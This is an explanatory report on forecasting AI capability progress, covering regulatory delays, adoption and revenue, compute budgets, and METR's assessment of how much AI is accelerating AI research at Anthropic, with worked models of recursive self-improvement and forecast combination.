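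The forecasters disagreed mainly about politics. Four of them put the chance that the US government would impose at least a month's delay at 25% to 30%, and another four put it at 55% to 70%. They also disagreed about how fast China would catch up if the United States slowed alone. Some thought that a month of delay might already be certain, but that a longer delay across the industry would probably need government action. They thought such action would be more likely after AI had caused a catastrophe.

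When Oscar added the panel's delays to the AI Futures Project's dates, the median date for TED-AI became seven to nine months later. That shift is close to the panel's mean delay and about twice its median delay. When an arrival date is already uncertain by several years, adding a range of possible delays moves its median by roughly the mean delay. The mean therefore summarizes the delays well in a long-range forecast, but not in the earlier example, where the result depends on whether one rule passes before a deadline.

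For a forecast to the end of 2027, a one-month delay lowers the expected ECI score by 1.2 points, well within the normal scatter of new records. A reasonable forecast might include a 5% to 10% chance of a delay of six months or more, which would lower the score by at least 7 points. That probability is a judgement based on the panel's much longer-term forecast.

Oscar's calculation assumes that a slowdown is equally likely whether AI advances quickly or slowly. If governments need time to act, most of the delay will occur in futures where progress was already slow. The late end of the forecast should then shift later by more than the early end does.

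## Adoption and the revenue it returns

A model has its abilities once its developer finishes training it, even if few people use them. Slow adoption therefore delays AI's effects on jobs and productivity much more than it delays capability. It can still slow capability progress, because customers' payments help buy compute for the next models and their use of current models can supply data and feedback for training.

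### Four stages at four speeds

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the best-known case that AI will change the economy slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on their paper, Narayanan divides the path from research to economic change into four stages.

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods and capabilities | Language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
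| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much AI helps people work | Making a capable system reliable |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Time to learn, and safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

The later stages depend on people and institutions, which better models can't easily speed up. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-20th-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) predicts slow effects even if capability keeps advancing rapidly, so its argument is no reason to lower a forecast of benchmark scores.

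Their main historical comparison is with factory electrification. A steam-powered factory ran all its machines from one large engine through belts, so owners stacked the floors around the engine and put some machines close to it, regardless of the order of the work. According to History News Network, the first owners to electrify simply replaced the steam engine with a dynamo, and productivity barely improved. *The Dynamo the Computer and ChatGPT* notes that in 1900, nearly two decades after the first power stations opened in New York and London, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories.

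The gains from electricity came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rebuilt the factory on a single floor. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) dates the move to individual motors to between 1880 and 1930. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) finds that productivity growth in US manufacturing sped up markedly only after the First World War. The IMF (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that the gains from steam were also slow and came only after 1830.

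Anyone who judged electric motors in 1900 by factory productivity would have badly underestimated what they could do. Radiology may be similar. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said medical schools should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Narayanan points out that forecasters still expect the profession to grow for decades, although nobody has identified an ability that explains this. Employment in radiology is therefore a poor guide to how well AI reads scans.

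### Access, occasional use and redesigned work

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the claim that people are adopting AI at unprecedented speed. They write that "deployment is not diffusion", because a company can give hundreds of millions of people a new feature that few of them use. After its fast start, ChatGPT apparently took another year to grow from 100 million users to 200 million. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day.

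That last figure is weaker evidence for slow adoption than it seems. Use rose sharply after GPT-5 began to choose the reasoning model automatically. Many people had evidently missed out on reasoning models mainly because they didn't select them from a menu. OpenAI could fix that in one release, whereas a factory owner had to put up a new building.

Widespread adoption can also coincide with little use at work. Narayanan's talk reports that 40% of US adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. If AI saves a quarter of the time in those hours, labour productivity rises by about 0.1% to 0.9%, the range given in the talk. These figures predate the rapid growth in agents.

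Since then, some products have been adopted extremely quickly. Between August 2025 and early June 2026, OpenAI recorded a 137-fold rise in individual non-developers using its Codex agent each week, and a 189-fold rise among those in organisations. Even the company's lawyers and recruiters had made it their main AI tool by about April. The 137-fold and 189-fold rises start from a small base and cover one product, so they don't measure the share of workers who use agents.

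Evidence that organisations have redesigned their work around AI is the hardest to find. In a survey by the American Medical Association, a majority of doctors used AI, but many uses were routine, such as transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. A forecaster should therefore ask what counts as use in a survey, how many hours that use covers, and whether it has changed the organisation's methods.

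### More ideas than scientists can test

Scientists are among the heaviest users of AI, so they are a useful example of what happens once adoption is well under way. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. Nearly half used AI every day, and only 7% used it rarely or never. On average they reported saving nearly seven hours a week, and they put most of it back into research.

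In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall reports that 41% of respondents said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years, such as physical experiments or data collection.

Time savings from AI can produce a backlog. Suppose a laboratory has ten ideas worth testing each month and can test eight. AI doubles the number of ideas to 20 and, by speeding up the analysis, raises the number of tests to nine. The laboratory now gets 12.5% more results, but its backlog grows by 11 ideas a month instead of two. Even with a better chatbot, it would need more equipment and technicians to get many more results.

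Scientists spend some of the time that AI saves them checking its output. Among those who save time with AI, 46% spend more than a quarter of the time saved on checking. A scientist who saves seven hours and spends a quarter of them checking keeps just over five.

The laboratory could still gain more than 12.5% if AI helped it choose better ideas to test. Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, asked Codreanu about this and learned that the survey had not examined the quality of the hypotheses. About half of the scientists said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, which is a reason not to assume that the choice of ideas has improved.

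The survey used online panels, so it may include too many frequent AI users, and people are often poor judges of how much time they save. Its finding about bottlenecks is easier to believe, because scientists know what they are waiting for. This finding applies most strongly to fields with physical experiments. Researchers in computational fields, including AI, can often test an idea entirely on a computer, but they may have to wait for chips.

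### Revenue as a measure

Revenue gives more weight to uses that customers value enough to pay for. It is one of Todd's favourite "benchmarks" because it is the hardest to game. By Todd's figures, the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, and OpenAI's three- to fourfold.

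*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports newer figures from Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing. The third row of the table shows how much revenue would grow in a year if it kept growing at that quarter's rate.

| Anthropic | Third quarter of 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.4 billion | $11.6 billion | $17 billion |
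| Growth on the previous quarter | | 144% | 47% |
| Same growth for a year | | 35 times | 4.7 times |
| Operating profit or loss | | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |

Anthropic's revenue rose twelvefold in a year, which is hard to reconcile with slow uptake. However, its growth in the latest quarter was closer to OpenAI's earlier rate than to its own. OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent sales projected over a year) was close to $50 billion at the end of September, according to investor documents cited in Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*.

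Revenue growth can slow without demand weakening. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter. Without them, growth would have been about 52%, so they explain little of the fall in growth from 144%. A shortage of computing power may explain more. Anthropic blamed its operating loss mainly on compute it had bought at high prices under short-term contracts, which a company short of customers would be unlikely to do.

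Accounting methods can also create false differences between companies. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains that when a customer pays a cloud provider $100 for one of Anthropic's services, Anthropic can use gross accounting, recording the full $100 as revenue and the provider's share as an expense. OpenAI uses net accounting for certain partner sales, recording only its own share. In September, news reports put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $70 billion because someone had adjusted the figure to match Anthropic's method. A forecaster who put that figure in the same series as the later $50 billion figure would wrongly record a 29% fall in revenue.

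Anthropic's third-quarter revenue annualizes to $68 billion, which is 36% above OpenAI's net figure but slightly below its gross one. Even the gross comparison is imperfect, because a quarterly total averages over three months of growth. Anthropic's annualized rate at the end of September was probably nearer $80 billion.

Gross revenue is the better measure of what customers will pay for AI. An estimate of the developer's compute budget must exclude the cloud provider's share of that revenue, because the developer can't spend it.

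### From revenue to compute two years later

Because large data centres take so long to build, a developer bases its contracts for 2028 on the revenue it now expects. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on compute and infrastructure. That equals 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, so the commitments make sense only if revenue keeps growing fast.

Suppose a developer earns $17 billion a quarter and spends 60% of it on compute, roughly Anthropic's share. As in the estimates of capital spending, the computing power a dollar buys grows by a factor of 1.32 a year, or 1.74 over two years. The table shows three possible revenue paths over eight quarters.

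| Revenue growth each quarter | Quarterly revenue after two years | Quarterly compute budget | Growth in computing power each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 47% | $371 billion | $222 billion | 6.2 times |
| Falls to 25% and stays there | $101 billion | $61 billion | 3.2 times |
| Falls to 31%, then by a third each quarter | $39 billion | $23 billion | 2.0 times |

On the first path, the developer's yearly compute bill would exceed the combined capital spending that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan for 2026. The developer would run out of chips to buy before it ran out of money. Even on the second path, its computing power would grow faster than the world's supply, which grows about 2.5-fold a year.

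On the third path, money becomes the limit. To keep its compute growing fourfold a year, the developer would need a budget of about $94 billion a quarter, $70 billion more than its revenue provides. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, enough to cover that gap for two quarters. Lenders could cover it for longer, but by then they would be lending to a company whose revenue was growing by 2% a quarter.

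If all the leading developers followed the third path and their largest training runs shrank in proportion, those runs would use a quarter of the compute that fourfold growth implies. By the rule of 6.5 × ln *f*, the resulting models would score 9 points lower on the ECI, a loss of nearly eight months of progress. Most of the effect would appear in models released in 2029, after developers had installed the chips and finished training.

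### Feedback from users, and the chips they take

Narayanan argues that adoption also limits capability directly, because models have finished learning from the internet and must now learn by doing. The talk gives the example of self-driving cars, which took decades, but does not estimate how large the effect is for other kinds of AI.

Ordinary use can produce training signals. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists using ChatGPT. On average, the scientists followed up on the answers to about a third of their requests, for instance to ask for a check or a revision. A developer with permission to train on such messages could learn which answers people found inadequate. But the messages rarely show whether the research succeeded, and having more users doesn't shorten the wait for slow results.

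Heavier use can slow research for a time, because customers and researchers compete for the same chips. If customers' share of OpenAI's compute rose from about 50%, its 2025 level, to 60%, researchers would have a fifth less compute. By the same rule, that would set progress back by about 1.5 ECI points, or five weeks, until the extra revenue paid for more chips.

### When to include adoption in a capability forecast

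A forecaster can usually leave adoption out of a capability forecast that runs to the end of 2027. Companies have already signed contracts for much of the compute for that period, and the trend of 14 points a year reflects the effects of recent revenue and user feedback. A longer forecast benefits from several revenue paths, as in the table, each with a probability.

A forecaster who treats slow adoption as evidence of weak models is confusing AI's capability with its effects. Suppose AI can read scans as well as a radiologist in 2028, but hospitals don't reorganise around it until 2040. The correct forecast is then 2028 for capability and 2040 for effects, and the average, 2034, is wrong for both.

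A long-range forecaster can also count the same slowdown twice. If they have already lowered their estimate of compute growth to 2.5 times a year because of chip supply, slow revenue matters only if it lowers growth further. On the third path, the extra loss over two years is about 3 ECI points rather than 9.

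## AI that speeds up AI research

AI companies increasingly use their models to develop the next ones. If better models speed up research, and faster research produces better models sooner, progress can accelerate without extra people or chips. Researchers call this feedback loop recursive self-improvement. So far it works mainly through people using AI tools rather than AI doing research alone.

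### Faster coding, faster researchers and faster progress

A large speedup in coding produces a much smaller speedup in AI progress, because each stage between the two includes something that AI hasn't sped up.

Suppose a researcher spends half the day coding, and AI makes coding ten times faster. The same work then takes 0.5 + 0.5/10, or 55%, of the time, so the researcher works about 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the other half of the work would remain, so the researcher would work only twice as fast.

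Testing ideas also takes compute. If labour and experiments matter equally, and AI doesn't increase the compute available for experiments, algorithmic research speeds up by a factor of the square root of 1.8, or about 1.34. Better algorithms supply only part of the growth in capability. If they supply half and larger training runs supply the rest, overall progress speeds up by a factor of 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.34, or about 1.17.

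In this example, coding ten times faster makes AI progress only 17% faster. Counts of code measure coding speed, staff surveys measure how much AI helps researchers, and capability indexes measure AI progress. A forecaster can't substitute one for another without stating the assumptions that connect them.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI is accelerating research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and records of AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis.

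METR had limited access, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). It saw scores for unreleased models but neither asked for nor received the chance to try them. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety. METR also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

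Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were near 1.3 times or 3 times. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Analysis of AECI scores | Growth since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate |
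|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The 95% interval covers only errors in each model's score. The estimate also depends on the assumed distribution of task difficulty, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternative distributions fitted the data about equally well. As with any index, a finding of "twice as fast" depends partly on the scale used.

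METR says the figure across all developers may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Anthropic also had a fairly slow period before late 2025, so some of its later acceleration may be catch-up. Epoch AI's public index showed no new acceleration up to mid-August, although it leaves out unreleased models. So 1.4 is a safer estimate than 1.9 for forecasting the best model from any company.

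METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace has doubled, AI's 80% share of the increase would by itself make progress 1.8 times as fast as before. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) put the figure at 1.7 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

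Interviewees named different causes. One researcher said people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now try far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although staff described "signs of life".

### What outsiders can check

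Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR says the company removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

METR published a chart of the scores, so the public can roughly check the index result. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew the chart under other assumptions and found that a jump at Claude Mythos Preview, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, also matched the points quite well. If the faster growth began ten weeks after the jump, the factor was 1.69. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that a single jump with no change of slope is a reasonable reading of the released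 models alone. The unreleased models make a lasting change more likely.

Outsiders can't check the 80% estimate, METR's finding about training compute, or its view on bottlenecks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. A forecaster who uses these conclusions is relying on METR's judgment. METR's independence is a reason to give that judgment some weight. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) notes that METR is a nonprofit funded by donations.

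Anthropic's public statements were less informative than its private ones. In August, the company published a report that put the speedup from AI at less than twofold. According to Brinsa, METR also read a private version, which gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure was plausibly above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

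### From doubled progress to researcher uplift

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's estimate to infer how much uplift Anthropic's researchers are getting. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

1. If training compute grows no faster than before, better algorithms must supply all the extra growth in effective compute. Suppose they used to supply half of all progress. Doubling the total then requires them to improve three times as fast, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. If they used to supply two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for doubt about the speedup and AI's share of it.
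2. Finding better algorithms takes labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, doubling the speed of labour raises research output by only √2. For research to go 2 to 3 times as fast, researchers must work 4 to 9 times as fast.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more effort. After several months of this, Cotra suggests, the uplift may need to be about tenfold.

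A tenfold uplift here means each researcher does ten days' work in a day. This is more valuable than having ten times as many researchers, because they would have to coordinate and would duplicate some of each other's work.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. In the table, algorithms are assumed to have supplied half of past progress, and the weight given to labour in research differs across the last three columns.

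| Overall pace due to AI | Pace of algorithmic progress | Uplift needed if labour's weight is 70% | If 50% | If 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 times | 4.8 | 9 | 39 |
| 1.7 times | 2.4 times | 3.5 | 5.8 | 19 |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 2.3 | 3.2 | 7.1 |

The calculation also assumes that index points rise linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain, but notes that it agrees surprisingly well with Anthropic staff's own estimate of their uplift, about 12 times. That agreement is weak support, because the staff figure comes from informal Slack polls in which employees voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence.

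### What developers report and what trials measure

People can badly misjudge how much AI helps them. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers could use AI on some tasks but not on others. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with an interval of 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and experts had forecast a cut of 38% to 39%, according to a summary of METR's work published on the mathematics education site 3Blue1Brown. Even after the trial, the developers thought AI had sped them up by about 20%.

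The models in that trial are now out of date. METR tried to repeat the trial with newer models and found some evidence of a speedup, but the method no longer worked well. METR had cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who took part. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that some developers stayed away, or held back certain tasks, because they expected AI to make the work much faster. Others ran several agents at once, so nobody could tell how long each task took. METR believes the true speedup was probably larger than it appears in the raw data.

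Surveys avoid these problems but depend on people's own estimates. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that the median respondent thought AI made their work three times as fast but multiplied its value by only 1.4 to 2. The speed estimate is higher because AI makes it easy to do extra work of little value. Looking back, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025, about when the trial measured a slowdown. This contrast is a reason to discount such estimates, although the trial tested different people and measured time rather than value.

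Companies' surveys of their own staff deserve more skepticism. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview, and Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks what exactly the question was and how long people spent answering it. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and question framing.

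### What eight times as much code implies

Records of finished work can help check these opinions. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026, its contributors added eight times as much code per day as they did from 2021 to 2024. In a note for METR, Thomas Kwa, who led the time-horizon paper, estimates what this increase implies for researchers.

Suppose coding and other work each take half of a researcher's time and matter equally to the result. If AI helps only with coding, producing eight times as much code multiplies the researcher's output by √8, or about 2.8.

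This answer hardly changes with how well code substitutes for other work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers will spend less time on it as coding gets faster. To produce eight times as much code in that time, they must be coding extremely fast, which frees many hours for everything else. If code is a good substitute, they will spend nearly all their time on it, so a smaller speedup per hour is enough to explain the eightfold rise. The larger speedup applies to a smaller share of their time, so the overall speedup is near 2.8 in both cases.

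The quality of the code matters more. In METR's early trial, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI (interval 1.2 to 2.6). If Anthropic's code is 1.8 times as long to do the same work, the real increase is about 4.4-fold and the uplift falls to 2.1. If half of the remaining code also adds nothing to research, the uplift falls to 1.5. People may also write more code because they enjoy using AI, whether or not it is the best use of their time.

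Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, though others at METR disagree with it. Under the first example's assumptions, an uplift of 2.5 makes algorithmic research 1.6 times as fast and overall progress 1.3 times as fast. That is at the low end of what METR considered possible for October.

| Source | Period | Quantity | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's trial | Early 2025 | Measured speed on coding tasks | 0.84 |
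| METR's survey | March 2026 | Self-reported value of work | 2 |
| Kwa's note for METR | April to June 2026 | Uplift inferred from code | About 2.5 |
| Anthropic's Slack polls | October 2026 | Self-reported speed | About 12 |
| Cotra | Autumn 2026 | Uplift inferred from the index | About 10 |

Better models could explain part of the rise between spring and autumn, but probably not all of it. If AI still helped only with code, a tenfold uplift would require a hundred times as much code as before. Cotra's figure therefore requires large gains in the rest of a researcher's work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting the results. METR's doubling may also overstate the true acceleration, or labour may matter more than Cotra assumes. If labour's weight is 70% and overall progress is 1.7 times as fast, the necessary uplift is only 3.5.

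### How far labour can replace experiments

The feedback loop slows mainly because researchers need compute to test their ideas. How much it slows depends on the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If the elasticity is 2 and researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company will use about 2% more compute per researcher.

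An elasticity above one means that more thinking can largely make up for fewer experiments, for example through better designs or smaller tests. Below one, the scarcer input limits how fast research can go. At zero, research needs labour and compute in fixed proportions, so extra labour alone doesn't help. The table shows how much faster research becomes if labour increases and compute stays the same, with equal weights on both.

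| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | None |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | None |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Cotra's calculation uses an elasticity of substitution between labour and compute of one. If the elasticity were 0.5, research could never go more than twice as fast, but doubling the overall rate of progress may require algorithms to improve three times as fast as before. So if METR's estimate is right, then probably either labour and compute are better substitutes than an elasticity of 0.5 implies, or AI is also helping researchers learn more from each experiment.

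*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated the elasticity from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek combined staff and compute between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, this gives an elasticity of 2.58.

The second version of the model counts experiments instead of raw compute. As frontier models grow, an experiment near their size takes more compute, so a company with twice the compute may not be able to run twice as many. This version gives an elasticity of −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which implies that compute limits research almost completely. The first version's estimate implies that it hardly limits research at all.

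The data are too weak to settle the matter, with only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption affects the second version most, because it makes the number of possible experiments constant. The ratio has probably changed, because experiments took most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2025. A forecaster should include elasticities both above and below one.

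Better AI can raise the limit on how much research speeds up. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats research tasks as poor substitutes for one another, but distinguishes between AI that does its present tasks more efficiently and AI that can do new ones. In the coding example, faster coding alone can never make the researcher more than twice as fast. If AI could also do half of the remaining work, the limit would rise to four times as fast. The model leaves out shortages of compute for experiments, which could still limit the speedup.

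### When growth compounds and when it fades

Ideas also get harder to find. To describe this, Whitfill and Wu use the equation

dA/dt = *θA*<sup>*φ*</sup>*F*<sup>*λ*</sup>.

Here *A* is the quality of algorithms, *F* is research effort (labour and compute combined), and *θ* is a constant. The exponent *φ* measures how past discoveries affect later ones. If *φ* is below one, proportional improvements get harder as algorithms get better. The exponent *λ* is at most one, and is lower when people working at the same time hinder or repeat each other's work.

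Suppose AI can fully replace human researchers and the amount of compute is fixed. Better algorithms then let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips. Whether this growth compounds depends on how much the algorithms improve for a given percentage increase in AI researchers (the elasticity).

| Elasticity | Condition for growth to compound |
|---|---|
| Above one | *φ* + *λ* > 1 |
| One | *φ* + (1 − *γ*)*λ* > 1, where *γ* is the weight of compute |
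| Below one | *φ* > 1 |

The last condition implies that a fixed number of human researchers would make ever faster progress even without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that *φ* has been well below one in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, so steady progress has required ever more researchers.

With an elasticity above one, a small difference in returns determines whether progress speeds up or slows down. Suppose algorithms take eight months to become twice as good. If *φ* + *λ* is 1.2, each further doubling takes 13% less time than the one before. Five doublings take 31 months, and in theory the number of doublings becomes infinite after about 62 months. If *φ* + *λ* is 0.8, each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before, and five take 54 months. Nobody has measured these exponents well enough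 to say whether their sum is above or below one.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calculates that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration, without growth in staff or compute, if each extra ECI point raised research productivity by at least 15%. This threshold doesn't require AI to replace researchers completely. One point takes about 17% more effective compute, so research productivity would have to rise roughly in step with effective compute. From the uplift engineers report, the paper estimates that research productivity has risen by around 9% per point since the launch of coding agents.

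By this estimate, the loop speeds up progress but is too weak to keep accelerating it. The estimate relies on self-reports and shares their faults, and the paper finds ample evidence that the gain per point has been rising. The estimate also came out before METR's assessment. If Cotra is right about a tenfold uplift, the current figure is probably higher than 9%.

METR's doubling doesn't by itself show that Anthropic has passed the threshold, because the company's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year and the test is what would happen if compute stopped growing. A more useful sign is whether the pace keeps rising while compute grows at its usual rate. If AECI stays on its new line, AI's growing help is only making up for harder ideas and the limited number of experiments. If the line gets steeper again, the loop may be starting to compound. dprkay suspects that this has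 already begun, with progress at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reaching twice the old rate only recently, but the errors in the scores are too large to confirm it.

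## Combining the parts and revising the forecast

After working through the trend and the things that might change it, a forecaster has a rate in points a year, some delays in months and a few probabilities. To combine these into one forecast, the forecaster has to decide how they interact, and that decision can change the result as much as any of the numbers.

### Three ways to combine factors

Sometimes the scarcest input limits total output. An AI chip needs both a processor and memory, so a manufacturer with processors for ten million chips and memory for six million can make only six million, and extra processors wouldn't raise that number. This rule fits short periods, before anyone can redesign the product or build another factory.

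Over a year or more, inputs can usually replace one another in part. A developer short of chips can look for methods that need less compute. On a logarithmic scale, effective compute is the sum of the contributions from compute and algorithms, so a gain in software offsets an equal loss in hardware. Adding the contributions this way suits a broad index such as the ECI, as long as neither input falls close to zero.

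A legal halt or a late grid connection is easier to treat as a delay, which adds time to the forecast without changing the rate of progress before or after it. Delays add up only if they don't overlap. If a data centre waits six months for a transformer and spends four of those months also waiting for a permit, it opens six months late rather than ten.

### Counting each factor once

A trend fitted to recent data already reflects the shortages, pauses and AI assistance of that period, so the forecaster should adjust it only for what will be different. Suppose the trend is 14 points a year, and AI assistance made progress 1.1 times as fast, on average, during the years it covers. If the forecaster expects a factor of 1.3 next year, the adjusted rate is 14 × 1.3/1.1, or about 16.5 points. Multiplying 14 by 1.3 would give 18.2 and count some of the assistance twice. Similarly, a memory shortage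 lowers the forecast only if it gets worse than it was during those years.

The error can be much larger when the recent period is unusual. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's internal index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards. Multiplying the faster rate by 1.7 to account for AI's contribution would give a forecast of about 49 points a year, but it would count that contribution twice because the 29 points already include it.

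### A worked forecast

Suppose an index rose 12 points a year over a period with little AI help and no unusual shortages, with half the rise coming from compute and half from software. For the coming year, the forecaster expects AI to double the pace of software progress and a chip shortage to cut compute's contribution to 4 points. A new law will also halt all work for two months.

| Step | Software | Compute | Gain in the year |
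|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| AI speeds up software research | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| Chips run short | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| Two-month halt | | | 13.3 |
| 10% chance of an 8-point break | | | 14.1 on average |

The halt leaves ten months of progress, so the expected gain without a break falls from 16 points to 16 × 10/12, or 13.3. If the law stopped only compute growth while software research continued, the gain would be 12 + 4 × 10/12, or 15.3 points. The break has a 10% chance of adding 8 points, so the forecast is a 90% chance of 13.3 points and a 10% chance of 21.3, with a long upper tail. The mean is 14.1 points, which isn't one of the possible outcomes.

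The table assumes that researchers can double their pace while chips are scarce, but they need chips for their experiments. If the shortage limits software's contribution to 9 points, the total falls to 13 before the halt and 10.8 after it, or 11.6 on average with the chance of a break. If software and compute had to grow in fixed proportions, 4 points from compute could support only 4 from software, so AI's help would add nothing and the gain after the halt would be 6.7 points. The same expectations about AI, chips and the law therefore give between 6.7 and 13.3 points before the break, depending on how far software can make up for missing hardware.

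### From ranges to a distribution

The forecaster doesn't know any of these numbers exactly. A simulation (often called a Monte Carlo simulation) handles this in three steps:

1. Draw a value for each uncertain quantity from its range.
2. Calculate the year's gain from those values.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and sort the results. The middle result is the median, and the central 90% of results form the 90% interval.

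A small version has few enough combinations to work out by hand. Suppose software contributes 9 or 12 points and compute 4 or 6, each with even odds. Suppose also that the halt has a 30% chance and the break 10%. If all four are independent, the median gain is 15 points and the mean is 15.5.

Software growth and compute growth are probably not independent, because a chip shortage also holds back experiments. The second column below assumes that low software growth always comes with low compute growth.

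| | Software and compute independent | Software and compute move together |
|---|---|---|
| Mean gain | 15.5 | 15.5 |
| Median gain | 15 | 15 |
| Chance of 13 points or less | 29% | 45% |
| Chance of 18 points or more | 26% | 42% |

Linking the two quantities does not change the centre of the forecast, but it makes both good and bad years much more likely. A simulation that draws every quantity independently will usually give too narrow a range of outcomes.

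### The AI Futures Model

The most detailed public model of this kind is AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). It starts from assumed paths for the leading developer's compute and human workforce. Effective compute determines how much of the developer's coding can be automated. Coding labour and compute determine how many experiments the developer can run. The value of each experiment depends on research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Research then improves the software, which raises effective compute, and the cycle repeats.

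The model gives dates for a series of milestones:

- With an Automated Coder, a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- With a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.
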